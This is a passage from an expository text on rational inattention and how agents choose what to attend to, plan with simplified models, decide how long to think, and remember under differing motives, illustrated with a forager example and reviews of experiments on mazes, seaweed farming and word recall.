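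In the first experiment, there were either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. The 28 students first chose between a safe option worth 50 points and a risky one that paid a little more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and much less if there were 49. More points meant a better chance of winning $20. When there were 51 red balls, students chose the risky option 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. With this option available, students chose the original risky option 56% of the time when there were 51 red balls. The new option gave students a reason to look carefully, and those who discovered that there were 51 red balls then chose the old one. If their perception had been equally noisy in both cases, adding the third option would not have made them choose the original risky option more often.

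The second experiment varied the reward for a correct answer from 5 to 95 points, this time towards a $40 prize. Average accuracy among the 52 students rose from 67% to 75%. This rules out a fixed capacity in bits, which would have kept accuracy the same. Dean and Neligh also checked whether each student's choices could be optimal under some cost of information, using an approach developed in Caplin and Dean's *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2014). They found no significant violation for 81% of the students.

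But mutual information did poorly as the measure of cost. With a constant price per bit, a student who is right with probability $p$ for a reward of $r$ should satisfy

$$\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{r}{\lambda}.$$

A student who is right 67% of the time for 5 points has odds of about 2 to 1. The formula predicts that for 95 points those odds will be raised to the 19th power, or about one mistake in 700,000 tries. The averages overstate the gap between prediction and behavior, since some students guessed at every reward level and others were nearly perfect throughout. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each student's accuracy at pairs of rewards. Accuracy rose significantly less than the formula predicts in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly more in 8. Caplin and Dean, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, also found that people responded less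 to incentives than the theory implies.

Another prediction is that students will stop looking when one case becomes likely enough. Suppose a student is right 70% of the time when the two cases are equally likely. If one case becomes 85% likely, looking is no longer worthwhile, and the student should always choose the answer for that case. The results were at least in the predicted direction. Between 33% and 46% of the students who should have stopped looking did so, depending on the odds, while between 3% and 14% of those who should have kept looking always gave the same answer.

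Mutual information failed most clearly in the fourth experiment, where 23 students had to judge whether more than 50 balls were red. In some rounds, the number of red balls ranged from 41 to 60. Mutual information treats all situations with the same payoffs alike, which is why the forager ignored rain no matter how little effort it took to observe. It therefore implies that students should be as likely to make a mistake with 60 red balls as with 51. Instead, their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each additional ball away from 50. The formula doesn't account for the greater difficulty of telling similar-looking situations apart.

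### Seaweed farmers who overlooked pod size

Rational inattention also assumes that agents know what is worth observing. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) proposes a model without this assumption. In the model, a farmer thinks each of many details has some probability of mattering to the harvest, and attending to any of them takes effort. If the farmer ignores a detail, it varies at random and the farmer doesn't remember how it varied.

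Suppose getting one detail right would raise a farmer's payoff by 30 a season and attending to it would lower the payoff by 1, but the farmer sees only a 2% chance that the detail matters. The expected gain is 0.6, which is less than 1, so ignoring the detail seems sensible. If the detail does matter, the farmer never notices the evidence and loses a net 29 every season. A rationally inattentive farmer would know the true odds and would therefore attend to the detail.

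Hanna and colleagues tested the model on the Indonesian islands of Nusa Penida, where farmers tie pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in shallow water and harvest them about five weeks later. The farmers had 18 years of experience on average. In a 2007 survey of 489 of them, 86% could not say how large their pods were and 87% would not guess the best size. Only 1% or 2% could not answer similar questions about the distances between lines and between pods.

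The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 farmers, they sorted the pods the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each group on separate lines. For the other 52, they planted a wider range of chosen sizes and also compared two distances between pods, 15 and 20 centimetres. The farmers were present for the planting and weighing and could see all the results.

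Pod size mattered a great deal. In the first group, the researchers estimated that the typical farmer could raise income by 7% by switching from their average size to the best size they already used, or by 23% by switching from their worst. In the second group, the estimated gain over the farmer's average was 38%. The researchers projected these gains from the trial harvests and did not measure later income. Farmers did notice distance, and they were already doing well on it. For 80% of those tested, 15 centimetres was best, and most already used about that distance.

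Taking part in a trial did not change pod sizes significantly. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of results from their own plot, showing which size had earned the most, and discussed it with them. About two months later, the share of farmers reporting a change in method had risen by 16 percentage points relative to a control group, in which 11% reported a change. Measured pod size had risen by about 7 grams relative to the control group, from an initial average of 106 grams.

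The evidence that the table made the difference is fairly good for pod size, where the change from the first follow-up to the second was significant ($p=0.003$), but weaker for reported changes in method ($p=0.15$). Pod size increased mainly among farmers whose own pods had been sorted. It changed little among those who had tried a wider range of sizes, although they stood to gain more. The table also told farmers which size was best, so some may have been following advice instead of noticing a pattern. Hanna and colleagues doubt this, because only about 10% of farmers had said beforehand that they would change methods if the government or a charity recommended it.

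Distance may have been easier to learn about because it is still visible at harvest, unlike a pod's original size. Past experience can also direct attention to the wrong things. Hanna and colleagues retell a case from northern India, where farmers who had replaced bullocks with tractors neglected the air filters and put blankets over the hoods in cold weather. An agent can correct such a mistake if its learning algorithm sometimes tests distinctions it has been ignoring, or if fear or hunger forces it to notice a neglected fact.

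### How defenders of the theory respond

Rational inattention requires only that people weigh the benefits of information against some cost, so economists can keep the theory without using mutual information to measure that cost. Matějka and McKay note that their choice rule for any single problem still holds if the total cost is a more general function of mutual information, with $\lambda$ as the marginal cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that costs based on other measures of information lead to a much wider range of choice rules.

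Dean's (2022) lecture on the experiments, *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, describes two changes to the mutual-information model. The first adds a cost for telling neighbouring situations apart, such as 50 and 51 red balls. The second raises the cost of additional accuracy, either by raising mutual information to a power or by replacing it with a related measure. Dean compares the models using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. On the combined data from the second and fourth experiments, mutual information alone scores 1,689. Adding the cost for neighbours lowers the score to 738, and adding the related measure lowers it to 421. Dean and Neligh (2023) reached the same overall conclusion in the published version of their paper.

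The repaired formula may not describe a stable feature of people. When Dean raises mutual information to a power, the best-fitting power is 4.23 for the second experiment, 0.94 for the fourth and 1.99 for both together. The fourth experiment did not vary the reward, so it provides little evidence about how costs rise with accuracy. Even so, researchers could not safely use a power fitted to one task to predict behaviour in another. The version of the theory that allows any cost is also hard to refute. In the second experiment, it required little more than that students choose sensibly and do not become less accurate as the reward rises.

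Defenders can also accept the seaweed study. In Hanna and colleagues' model, farmers allocate their attention optimally given their beliefs, but they wrongly believe that pod size is unlikely to matter. The theory then no longer guarantees that inattention does little harm, and defenders need separate evidence of what people believe to predict what they will overlook.

The theory does better at explaining where people direct attention when they know what is at stake. Dean discusses a model by Bartoš and co-authors in which an employer or landlord believes that applicants from one group are worse on average and decides how closely to examine each application. Information is most useful about applicants close to the line between acceptance and rejection. An employer who would reject the average applicant from either group therefore looks less closely at the group they think is worse, so fewer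 of its strong candidates stand out. A landlord who would accept the average applicant from either group looks more closely at that group and finds more reasons to refuse. Both patterns hurt that group. Dean and Neligh cite a 2016 field experiment by Bartoš and co-authors in labour and housing markets as support for the theory, although it was not designed to test what form the cost of information takes.

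## How an agent finds a good summary without examining everything

In the examples so far, we scored the summaries ourselves. We found that the forager should track predators and ignore rain by comparing its payoffs in all eight situations. A forager that could make this comparison would already have worked out the best action in each situation, which is the work a summary is supposed to save.

The number of possible summaries doubles with each additional thing the agent could leave out. If someone planning a route through a maze wants to think about only some of its seven obstacles, there are 2⁷ = 128 subsets to choose from. To score one exactly, the planner has to find the best route given those obstacles and then check how that route turns out in the full maze. With 20 obstacles, there are more than a million subsets. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*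 (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) points out that searching for the best simplified model in this way takes more computation than planning with everything included. Finding the best grouping of situations is NP-complete even for someone who knows every payoff, and an agent in an unfamiliar place doesn't know them. It has to use a method that requires less computation, even though that method will sometimes choose badly.

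### Deciding how long to think

An agent faces the same difficulty with any computation that might improve a decision, because it can't know the result before doing the computation. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent should treat computations like other actions and estimate their utility. Schut and Wooldridge give the example of a chief executive who can close some factories now or spend a week running a simulation first. The simulation is worth running only if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the harm of waiting a week.

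Let $\hat U(a)$ be the agent's current estimate of the utility of action $a$, and $\hat U_k(a)$ its estimate after computation $k$. If the agent expects to act straight after the computation, the value of computation is

$$\text{VOC}(k)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat U_k(a)\big]-\max_a \hat U(a)-\text{cost}(k).$$

The agent carries out the computation with the highest value, updates its estimates and repeats this until no computation has a positive value. Then it takes the action that looks best.

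The formula also applies to observations. If the forager knows only how likely each of its three facts is, and each check reduces its payoff by 0.5, then the value of a check is the rise in expected payoff minus 0.5. Checking for a predator raises the expected payoff from 0 to 2.25, for a value of 1.75. Checking for food first has a value of −0.5, because the forager would hide whether or not it found food. Once the forager knows that no predator is near, checking for food raises the expected payoff from 2.5 to 4, for a value of 1. Checking for rain never has a positive value. The forager therefore checks for a predator, checks for food only if no predator is near, and averages 2.65 after subtracting 0.5 for each check.

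Which option an agent should check first can also depend on the value of its other options. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, give an example, restated here with three feeding sites. Site A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, site B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and site C has a known value. Checking A or B subtracts 0.2 from the forager's gain. The forager should start by checking A if C is worth 0, but B if C is worth 1, so no fixed ranking of the two checks is right in both cases.

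The formula also looks only one step ahead, which can make an agent stop too soon. The forager in the earlier example can look for two signs, and food is on the left exactly when both are present or both are absent. On a day without predators, neither sign alone changes the odds, so each check has a value of −0.5 and the forager guesses, for an average payoff of 2.5. Checking both signs would yield 4, minus 1 for the checks, for a net payoff of 3. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule calls for another computation, the best possible policy also continues, so the rule never makes an agent continue when it should stop.

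*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement from carrying it out and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for each computation in the sequence. To find this value, the agent has to solve another decision problem, in which the situations are its possible beliefs and the actions are computations. That problem can be bigger than the original one. Deciding how long to spend on it would be a third decision problem, and so on without end.

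Hay and colleagues show that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the payoff lost per computation. For the forager that knows only the odds, this is 3.6/0.5, or about seven checks. There may still be no limit on a single decision. Suppose one option is worth 1/2 and another succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with both rates equally likely. The agent can simulate the uncertain option, and each simulation reduces its payoff by 0.005. Its best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two, which alternating results can postpone indefinitely. The one-step rule stops at a difference of one, because a single further simulation could not change the choice. Its average net payoff is 0.523, compared with 0.532 for the best policy.

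An agent can escape the regress by following a simple rule without deliberating about whether to follow it. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used the one-step assumption in a program that plays the board game Othello. Although they showed that the assumption does not hold in general, their program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

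### Which obstacles people keep in mind

An agent also has to decide which parts of a problem to think about. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the result a construal, the subset of a task's elements that a planner includes in its simplified model of that task. They score a construal $C$ by

$$\text{VOR}(C)=U(\pi_C)-|C|,$$

where VOR stands for "value of representation", $\pi_C$ is the best plan for a world that contains only the elements in $C$, $U(\pi_C)$ is how well that plan does in the real world, and $|C|$ is the number of elements. For example, someone might plan to pull a coffee table across the room without thinking about the couch behind them. The plan works in their simplified model, but when they carry it out they back into the couch.

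Leaving an element out of a construal means planning as if it did not exist. This can be worse than being unsure whether it is present. A forager that leaves out predators searches wherever the food is and averages −1. One that knows the odds of a predator but can't tell whether one is near hides and gets 0. If each element included in a construal reduces its score by 1, a construal with only the food scores −2, one with the food and the predator scores 1.6, and adding the rain lowers this to 0.6.

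Ho and colleagues proposed that people choose construals with high scores, a process they call value-guided construal. They tested this with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven other obstacles that changed from maze to maze. In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through twelve mazes to a goal. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. The model assigned each of 84 obstacles a probability of being in a person's construal. People tended to report high awareness of obstacles with a probability above one half and low awareness of the others.

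But obstacles that affect a route are often close to it, so people might simply have noticed what they passed. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four "critical mazes" in which some obstacles mattered to the choice of route but were far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared after the first move, so people had to plan in advance. Afterwards, 78 people picked which of two locations an obstacle had occupied. They were more accurate and more confident about obstacles that the model included.

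Two control groups answered the same memory questions without having planned. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of markers along a route that an original participant had taken. The model still helped predict the original participants' memory after Ho and colleagues accounted for what the control groups remembered, so looking at the obstacles and moving past them do not fully explain that memory.

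Ho and colleagues also compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors. Some came from methods that search possible routes without simplifying the maze, and others were distances, such as the distance from an obstacle to the start. They put all eleven predictors into one statistical model and removed each in turn to see how much worse the fit became. In the first experiment, removing an obstacle's distance from the person's route raised the error score by 1,080, while removing value-guided construal raised it by 499. For memory in the critical mazes, the increases were 6 for distance from the route and 112 for value-guided construal. Distance therefore matters, but it can't explain why people remember distant obstacles that affected their plans.

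These experiments do not explain how people find a good construal. Ho and colleagues computed the model's predictions by planning with every possible subset of obstacles and scoring each plan in the full maze. They state that this procedure is not meant to describe what people do.

### Building the model while using it

Chen and colleagues offer an account of how people might do it. In their just-in-time model, the planner doesn't compare construals at all. It starts to simulate a plan and adds objects only when the simulation is about to run into them. At the start, its model of the scene contains only the moving object, the goal and anything that is the same in every task, such as the cross in the middle of the maze. The planner then repeats four steps:

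1. Simulate: move the object one step forward in the simplified model.
2. Look ahead: check the real scene around the place that the simulation has reached or is about to enter.
3. Encode: add any object found there to the model. In a maze, also plan a new route from the current position.
4. Forget: drop some of the objects that the simulation has not used for a while.

Suppose there are seven obstacles. One lies on the straight route to the goal, and a second blocks the way around it. The simulation follows the straight route until it reaches the first obstacle, turns aside, reaches the second, and turns again. The finished construal contains only these two obstacles. The simulation never comes near the other five, so the planner never has to decide whether they matter.

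The resulting construal supports the route that the planner happened to simulate, which may not be the best one. Suppose two routes look equally short, but an obstacle blocks one of them farther on. Value-guided construal always includes this obstacle, because a planner that ignored it might go the wrong way. The just-in-time planner includes the obstacle only if it starts along that route.

Chen and colleagues first tested their just-in-time model on the data from Ho and colleagues. For memory in the critical mazes, it and value-guided construal made similar predictions and did almost equally well. They differed more in experiments where people had to uncover hidden obstacles with a mouse before moving. The just-in-time model's predictions of which obstacles people would uncover correlated with their behavior at 0.88 in the original mazes and 0.95 in the critical mazes, compared with 0.65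 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. This comparison favors a model of discovery, though, because people can't decide that a hidden obstacle is irrelevant without some idea of where it is.

In a new experiment with a different task, 220 people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles. On some rounds, they then had to choose which of two positions an obstacle had originally been in. The models again made similar predictions about what people would remember, so Chen and colleagues ran a further experiment with 50 people to tell the models apart. The floor now had five sections, and people predicted which one the ball would land in. Some obstacles were certain to deflect the ball, but it would have landed in the same section without them. Others had only about an even chance of touching the ball, but would change where it landed if they did.

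| What the models had to predict | Just-in-time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles uncovered, original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Obstacles uncovered, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Memory, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Memory, falling ball | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Memory, falling ball, obstacles chosen to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The negative correlation in the last row means that people tended to remember the obstacles that value-guided construal predicted they would ignore. They remembered what the ball would hit, whether or not it affected the answer. Chen and colleagues did not adjust the just-in-time model to fit this result, but used the same settings as in the previous experiment. In another experiment, they swapped the entrance and exit of a teleporter, which changed the ball's path but hardly affected how the scene looked. People picked the correct position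 69% of the time for obstacles in the ball's path, and did no better than chance for the others. This is good evidence that simulation, and not just the look of the scene, determines what people store.

The formula from Ho and colleagues can still be used to judge construals, even if people don't use it to choose them. By that standard, storing an obstacle that doesn't affect the answer is slightly wasteful. But the formula leaves out the work of finding out that the obstacle doesn't affect the answer.

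Chen and colleagues included that work when they compared planning methods in 40 randomly generated mazes. They scored each method by the length of its route, with a penalty for every position it examined while planning and another for every obstacle it stored. The just-in-time method did best under most combinations of penalties, and it stored fewer obstacles on average than value-guided construal. It lost in two cases:

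- Value-guided construal did best when computation was free and storing an obstacle cost little.
- Planning with every obstacle did best when computation was expensive and storage was cheap, presumably because the just-in-time method has to plan again after each discovery.

The just-in-time method depends on two features of these tasks. Objects affect each other only when they are close together, so the planner can find what matters by looking near the simulated path. The planner can also look at any part of the scene whenever it needs to. A forager that simulates the walk to its food would notice a log across the path, but it could miss a hawk circling high above. If it plans the walk from its burrow, it has to rely on memory, which may not include the log.

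The tasks were also simple because nothing in the scene moved while people planned, only a handful of objects mattered, and the instructions specified which object to follow. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to imagined scenes and logical reasoning, but they did not test this.

### Starting coarse and refining

An agent that faces the same task many times can start with a crude summary and add detail later. Rosas compares this to infants learning to walk, who seem to concentrate first on staying upright. The difficulty is knowing when to add detail. If the agent adds it too early, it has to learn about many separate situations before learning anything useful about the whole task. If it waits too long, it keeps practicing with a summary that can't get any better.

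Practice reduces the learning error but not the abstraction error. Rosas's rule is to add detail once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. The rule follows from a bound on the error in the agent's value estimates. This bound is the sum of the two errors divided by $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

To see where the bound comes from, let $W$ be the agent's estimates of the value of every situation. Let $TW$ be the estimates after one exact update, in which the agent looks one step ahead from each situation and assumes that it will take the best action. The true values $V^*$ stay the same when updated. Updating two different sets of estimates also shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. If $\|\cdot\|$ denotes the largest difference over all situations, then

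$$\|W-V^*\|\le\|W-TW\|+\|TW-TV^*\|\le\|W-TW\|+\gamma\,\|W-V^*\|,$$

and rearranging gives

$$\|W-V^*\|\le\frac{\|W-TW\|}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent with a coarse summary can't make the exact update, because it has to treat merged situations alike. The difference between its estimates $W$ and their exact update $TW$ is therefore at most the sum of the learning error and the abstraction error. The learning error is how much the estimates would still change if the agent kept updating within its simplified problem. The abstraction error is how much the exact update can differ between situations that the agent has merged.

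Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, the learning error is 0.5 and the abstraction error is 0.1. The estimates are off by at most 10 × 0.6 = 6. A more detailed summary that halves the abstraction error would lower this limit only to 5.5. But each update with the current summary cuts the learning error by at least a tenth, so 16 more updates bring it below 0.1 and lower the limit to less than 2. After that, most of the remaining error comes from the summary, and further updates can't bring the limit below 1.

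Rosas's summaries group actions as well as situations. For example, a walker moves the right leg when the left foot is on the ground and the left leg when the right foot is. Both actions advance the free leg, so a summary can treat them as one. The encoders that produce these summaries can be random, and a setting determines how much detail they keep. More detailed encoders are not always strict refinements of coarser ones, because they do not always split the coarser encoders' groups.

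Rosas tested the rule on three standard tasks set on small grids. The agent must find its way through doorways in Four Rooms, pick up and drop off a passenger in Taxi, and use a key to open a door on the way to the goal in DoorKey. The table shows how much detail the adaptive summary kept when the agent's policy first became optimal, compared with the best exact grouping. All figures are percentages of the full problem's detail, measured in bits for the adaptive summary and in number of groups for the exact one.

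| Task | Exact grouping | Adaptive summary | Detail about situations | Detail about actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 95% | 32% | 37% | 86% |
| Taxi | 33% | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| DoorKey | 20% | 13% | 37% | 36% |

The size of the adaptive summary is the product of the last two columns. In Four Rooms, the reduction came mostly from merging situations, while in Taxi it came mostly from merging actions, since picking up and dropping off only matter in a few places. Bisimulation, which groups situations but keeps every action separate, gave no reduction in any of the three tasks. The adaptive summaries can be smaller than the exact ones because they only have to preserve enough information to identify the best action, not the value of every action.

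A fourth task tested how the share of detail an agent can discard changes as the problem grows. The agent looks after a ring of machines that are more likely to fail when their neighbors have failed, and it can restart one at a time. Each additional machine doubles the number of possible situations. As the ring grew, the agent could reach 99% of the best possible performance with a steadily smaller share of the full detail. Its summaries mostly recorded local patterns of failure, such as how many machines in a row were down.

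Rosas gave the agent the exact probabilities and rewards for every situation, so these tests don't solve the problem of scoring summaries without the full model. The program used them to calculate how different any two choices were, and built its summaries from those differences. The results show that the rule can stop at a good level of detail, but not that an agent could find one from experience. Rosas suggests estimating both errors from samples as a next step.

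The program also compared the learning error with the average abstraction error, while the bound uses the worst-case error. In a task with 500 equally weighted situations, the worst-case error can be up to 500 times the average. An agent that follows the rule as tested could therefore have a serious error in one rare situation and no signal to add detail there.

### When each method works

An agent that has faced many similar tasks can also learn beforehand what tends to matter. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, describe a driver from North Dakota who has learned to watch for ice and one from southern California who may have learned to ignore it. They model this by adding a learned bias $H(C)$ to the score of each construal, so that the probability of choosing a construal is

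$$P(C)\propto e^{\text{VOR}(C)+H(C)}.$$

In a simulation, a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drove over one of two icy patches. A driver with a strong bias drove over both and risked sliding into parked cars, because the bias outweighed the value of noticing the ice.

Learning in advance can also reduce the work of scoring construals. For more realistic driving scenes, Banerjee and colleagues trained a single neural network that can choose actions given any subset of the objects on the road. They could then test a construal by hiding the objects it leaves out, without computing a new plan each time. Training takes a lot of computation, but the agent can use the network for many later decisions. An agent can save more computation by relying on the bias alone and not scoring construals at all, but then nothing corrects the bias when conditions change.

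Learned relevance therefore suits tasks that resemble earlier ones. It is also the only one of these methods that can protect an agent from a danger that it can't see and wouldn't survive. For example, a forager that has inherited a habit of checking for hawks looks up before it has seen one. Discovery on demand suits unfamiliar places, if what matters is visible and close to the path the agent is considering. A visitor to a new building can find a way around the furniture without having learned anything about the building.

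Refining a summary after errors can reveal distinctions that neither experience nor a look around would suggest, but the agent must face repeated tasks, and its mistakes must be tolerable and leave some evidence. Suppose the forager with three facts to track starts with a single internal state. Its best action is to hide, which earns 0 in all eight situations. Because the result is the same every day, the forager never finds out that it could average 3.6 with a better summary. To learn this, it would have to forage occasionally, and picking a side at random earns 2.5 on average when no predator is near but −47.5 when one is.

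An agent can combine the methods so that each covers what another misses. The forager could inherit the habit of checking for predators, look ahead for logs when it plans a walk, and learn over several weeks which bushes are worth a visit. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that people crossing their hometown might start with landmarks they remember from earlier trips and use lookahead to fill in the rest of the route.

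## How motives steer attention and memory

So far, the forager with three facts to track has had the same payoffs every day. Animals and people have several needs that rise and fall at different times, so a fact can be very useful in the morning and useless by evening. The agent then has to choose which need to serve as well as how to serve it.

A forager with limited resources can't work on all its needs at once, so something has to determine which need directs its attention. This is true even if a single utility function can score every outcome, by counting hunger and thirst as part of the situation and making food worth more to a hungry forager.

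### A queue with interrupts

*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) treats the human mind as a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time. In a tenth of a second it handles about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words. Memorising one pair of nonsense syllables can take 30 seconds.

Such a processor can serve many needs by taking them in turn. A need creates a goal, and if the agent is busy, the goal waits in a queue. The agent moves on when it has reached its current goal, found a result that is good enough, run out of time, or tried every method it knows. A goal can include side conditions. Simon's example is a gentleman who wants to satisfy his hunger, but only by eating cooked roast beef with a knife and fork while wearing a dinner jacket.

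A queue works only if the needs together take little of the available time and each goal arises early enough. Suppose the forager can survive 20 days without food and 3 days without water, and finding either takes up to a day. Thirst has to become urgent by the end of the second day, but hunger doesn't have to until the end of the nineteenth. In Simon's model, each drive grows with the time since the agent last satisfied it, and generally grows faster if the body stores less of what it needs. Once the drive passes a threshold, it interrupts whatever the agent is doing.

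A predator's arrival leaves even less time, so Simon adds a process that watches for trouble almost continuously and can interrupt the agent's current task. Sudden events, bodily needs, and memories such as an anxious thought can all trigger an interruption. Simon argues that much of what we call emotion is this system at work.

An agent of this kind always uses part of its limited resources to track facts that its current goal doesn't need. A forager digging for roots still has to listen for snapping twigs, which could mean a predator is near. Practice can reduce interruptions. Simon describes a novice cyclist who keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road. With more skill, the cyclist treats talking and staying upright as a single goal and seldom has to break off the conversation.

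### What may interrupt

A forager that stopped for every noise would never finish digging. Suppose it knows where the food is and hears a noise that means a predator is nearby with probability $p$. If the expected value of continuing to dig is $4-50p$ and the value of hiding is 0, the forager should stop only if $p$ is above 0.08. If it is starving and food is worth 10 more than usual, the expected value of digging becomes $14-50p$, and the threshold rises to 0.28.

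Working out $p$ carefully would itself interrupt the digging. The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a filter that acts before the agent has thought about a motive. In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) describe giving each new motive a quick, rough score for importance and urgency, which they call its insistence. The motive gets the agent's attention only if its insistence is above a threshold, which can rise while the agent is doing something important and urgent. Once a motive gets through, the agent can assess it more carefully.

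Assessing a goal carefully requires separating its importance from its urgency. At a quarter to five, someone who wants to catch the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes left, after which the goal is worthless. A student whose essay loses five points for each day it is late still gains by finishing it after the deadline. Urgency can also rise and fall with the seasons, as it does for planting seeds.

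The filter has to be fast, so it makes mistakes, and it can let through a motive the agent has already considered and rejected. Beaudoin and Sloman use this to explain some emotional states. For example, thoughts of a loved one tend to interrupt whatever a person is doing, although a very demanding task may keep them out. *Mental Perturbance* (2020) develops the idea into an account of repetitive thoughts that people struggle to control.

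Beaudoin and Sloman also doubt that people have a single scale for comparing their motives. A person might be able to rank plans by their effect on health and by their effect on friendships, but have no way to weigh one effect against the other. They add that people's preferences are not always transitive. Someone may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, and no utility function can represent such preferences.

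For an agent like this, a summary has a separate decision loss for each motive. The agent can reject a summary that has a higher loss than another for every motive. But it may have no way to choose between one that helps it protect its health and one that helps it protect its friendships. The forager avoids this problem only because its table puts food and danger on the same scale.

The 1991 paper describes an untested design. Beaudoin was still writing a simulation in which a nursemaid looks after robot babies that fall into ditches, run out of battery power and hit each other when crowded. The nursemaid receives more alarms than she can handle.

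### What people remember when it pays

Psychologists usually study the effect of motives on memory by attaching points or money to what people have to learn. In a typical experiment on value-directed remembering, people see a list of words and earn a different number of points for each one they recall. The points represent how much it matters to remember something in everyday life. *Prioritizing meaning* gives the example of a patient for whom the name of a new medicine matters more than the receptionist's name.

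Babu, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy effects and value directed recall of sub- and supra-span word lists*, gave 46 students 48 lists of 3, 6, 9 or 12 words. Each word appeared for two seconds with a value from 1 to 12, and the students didn't know how long each list would be. They recalled a much larger share of the words worth 9 to 12 points than of those worth 1 to 4. The difference was 2.33 standard deviations (psychologists usually call 0.8 large), and it varied with list length.

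The effect of value on memory seems to be partly strategic. Babu and colleagues cite studies in which it grew over the first few lists, as people discovered how little they could remember. They also cite a study in which it persisted after people learned that the values no longer mattered, which suggests that it is also partly automatic.

Older adults recall fewer words than younger adults but still tend to remember the valuable ones, according to *Memory Selectivity in Older Age* (2023). In *The perceived importance of words in large font guides learning*, each extra point a word was worth raised the odds of recalling it by about 11%, so ten extra points would multiply the odds by about 2.8.

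However, the number of points doesn't fully determine what people remember. In *Framing effects in value-directed remembering*, Murphy and Knowlton (2022) told some people how many points they had scored and others how many they had lost by forgetting words. Points scored and points lost always add up to the same total, so an agent that only maximised points would behave the same way in both cases. But people favoured valuable words more strongly when they were told about gains.

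The kind of reward matters too. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for the Beneficial Effect of Reward on Working Memory*, combined 51 studies with 1,767 participants and found that rewards improved short-term memory, but money helped less than other rewards. *Age Differences in Motivated Cognition* covers 73 studies of memory with 5,837 participants. Overall, motivation helped older and younger adults about equally, but younger adults responded more to money and older adults more to social and emotional rewards.

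People don't seem to make a special effort to forget items that are harmful to remember. In the four experiments in *Less Than Zero?* (2025), Hackländer, Schlüter and colleagues gave some words negative values, so that recalling them would apparently lower a person's score. When the researchers later asked for every word regardless of its value, people remembered the negative words no worse than those worth zero.

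There is also a question about what these experiments measure. Many of them show people old and new pictures and count how many old ones they recognise. But a person can score higher simply by saying "old" more often. Researchers separate the two with

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of old pictures that a person calls old, $F$ is the share of new pictures that they wrongly call old, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations. Suppose someone recognises 80% of the old pictures worth £10 and 60% of those worth 20p. If they also wrongly accept 40% of new pictures marked £10 and 20% of those marked 20p, $d'$ is 1.09 for both. Their memory is equally good at either price.

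Nagel, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Memory for rewards guides retrieval*, tested how rewards affect recognition memory in three online experiments with 200, 205 and 187 people. Participants studied 128 pictures with rewards attached and tried to pick them out from 128 new ones about 24 hours later. In the first experiment, people's memory of the rewards influenced their answers. In the second, reward affected both memory strength and willingness to call a picture "old". The third used rewards of 20p and £10, chosen to strengthen the effect on memory, but reward changed only people's willingness to answer "old".

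Being more willing to say "old" to high-reward pictures made sense given the payments. In the third experiment, correctly saying "old" earned the picture's reward, correctly saying "new" earned £5.10, and any mistake lost £5.10. To maximize their winnings, people should have said "old" to a £10 picture if they were at least 40% sure, but to a 20p picture only if they were at least 66% sure. The objection that rewards change people's answers rather than their memories is weaker for word lists, because people have to produce the words themselves, although they can choose which to say first. There is therefore strong evidence that stakes affect what people report, but more mixed evidence that they strengthen the memories themselves.

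### Facts for goals that have not arisen yet

In these experiments, people knew what each item was worth when they learned it. But an agent often has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will want. Our forager ignores rain, although a record of it would be worth 1.5 on average if the forager later became thirsty and could set out a shell from its burrow.

Let $q$ be the probability that the forager becomes thirsty. The record is worth $1.5q$, so if keeping it lowers the payoff by 0.3, the forager should keep it when $q$ is above 0.2. The table shows the best use of each additional memory state.

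| States | What the forager keeps | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Predator and, if there is none, food side | 3.6 |
| 4 | Also rain, if it is safe with food on the left | 3.6 + 0.675$q$ |
| 5 | Also rain, whenever it is safe | 3.6 + 1.35$q$ |
| 6 | Also rain in every situation | 3.6 + 1.5$q$ |

A forager with only three states could record rain instead of the food side. It would then average $2.25+1.35q$, which is less than 3.6 unless thirst is certain. Possible future goals mainly affect what an agent does with spare memory.

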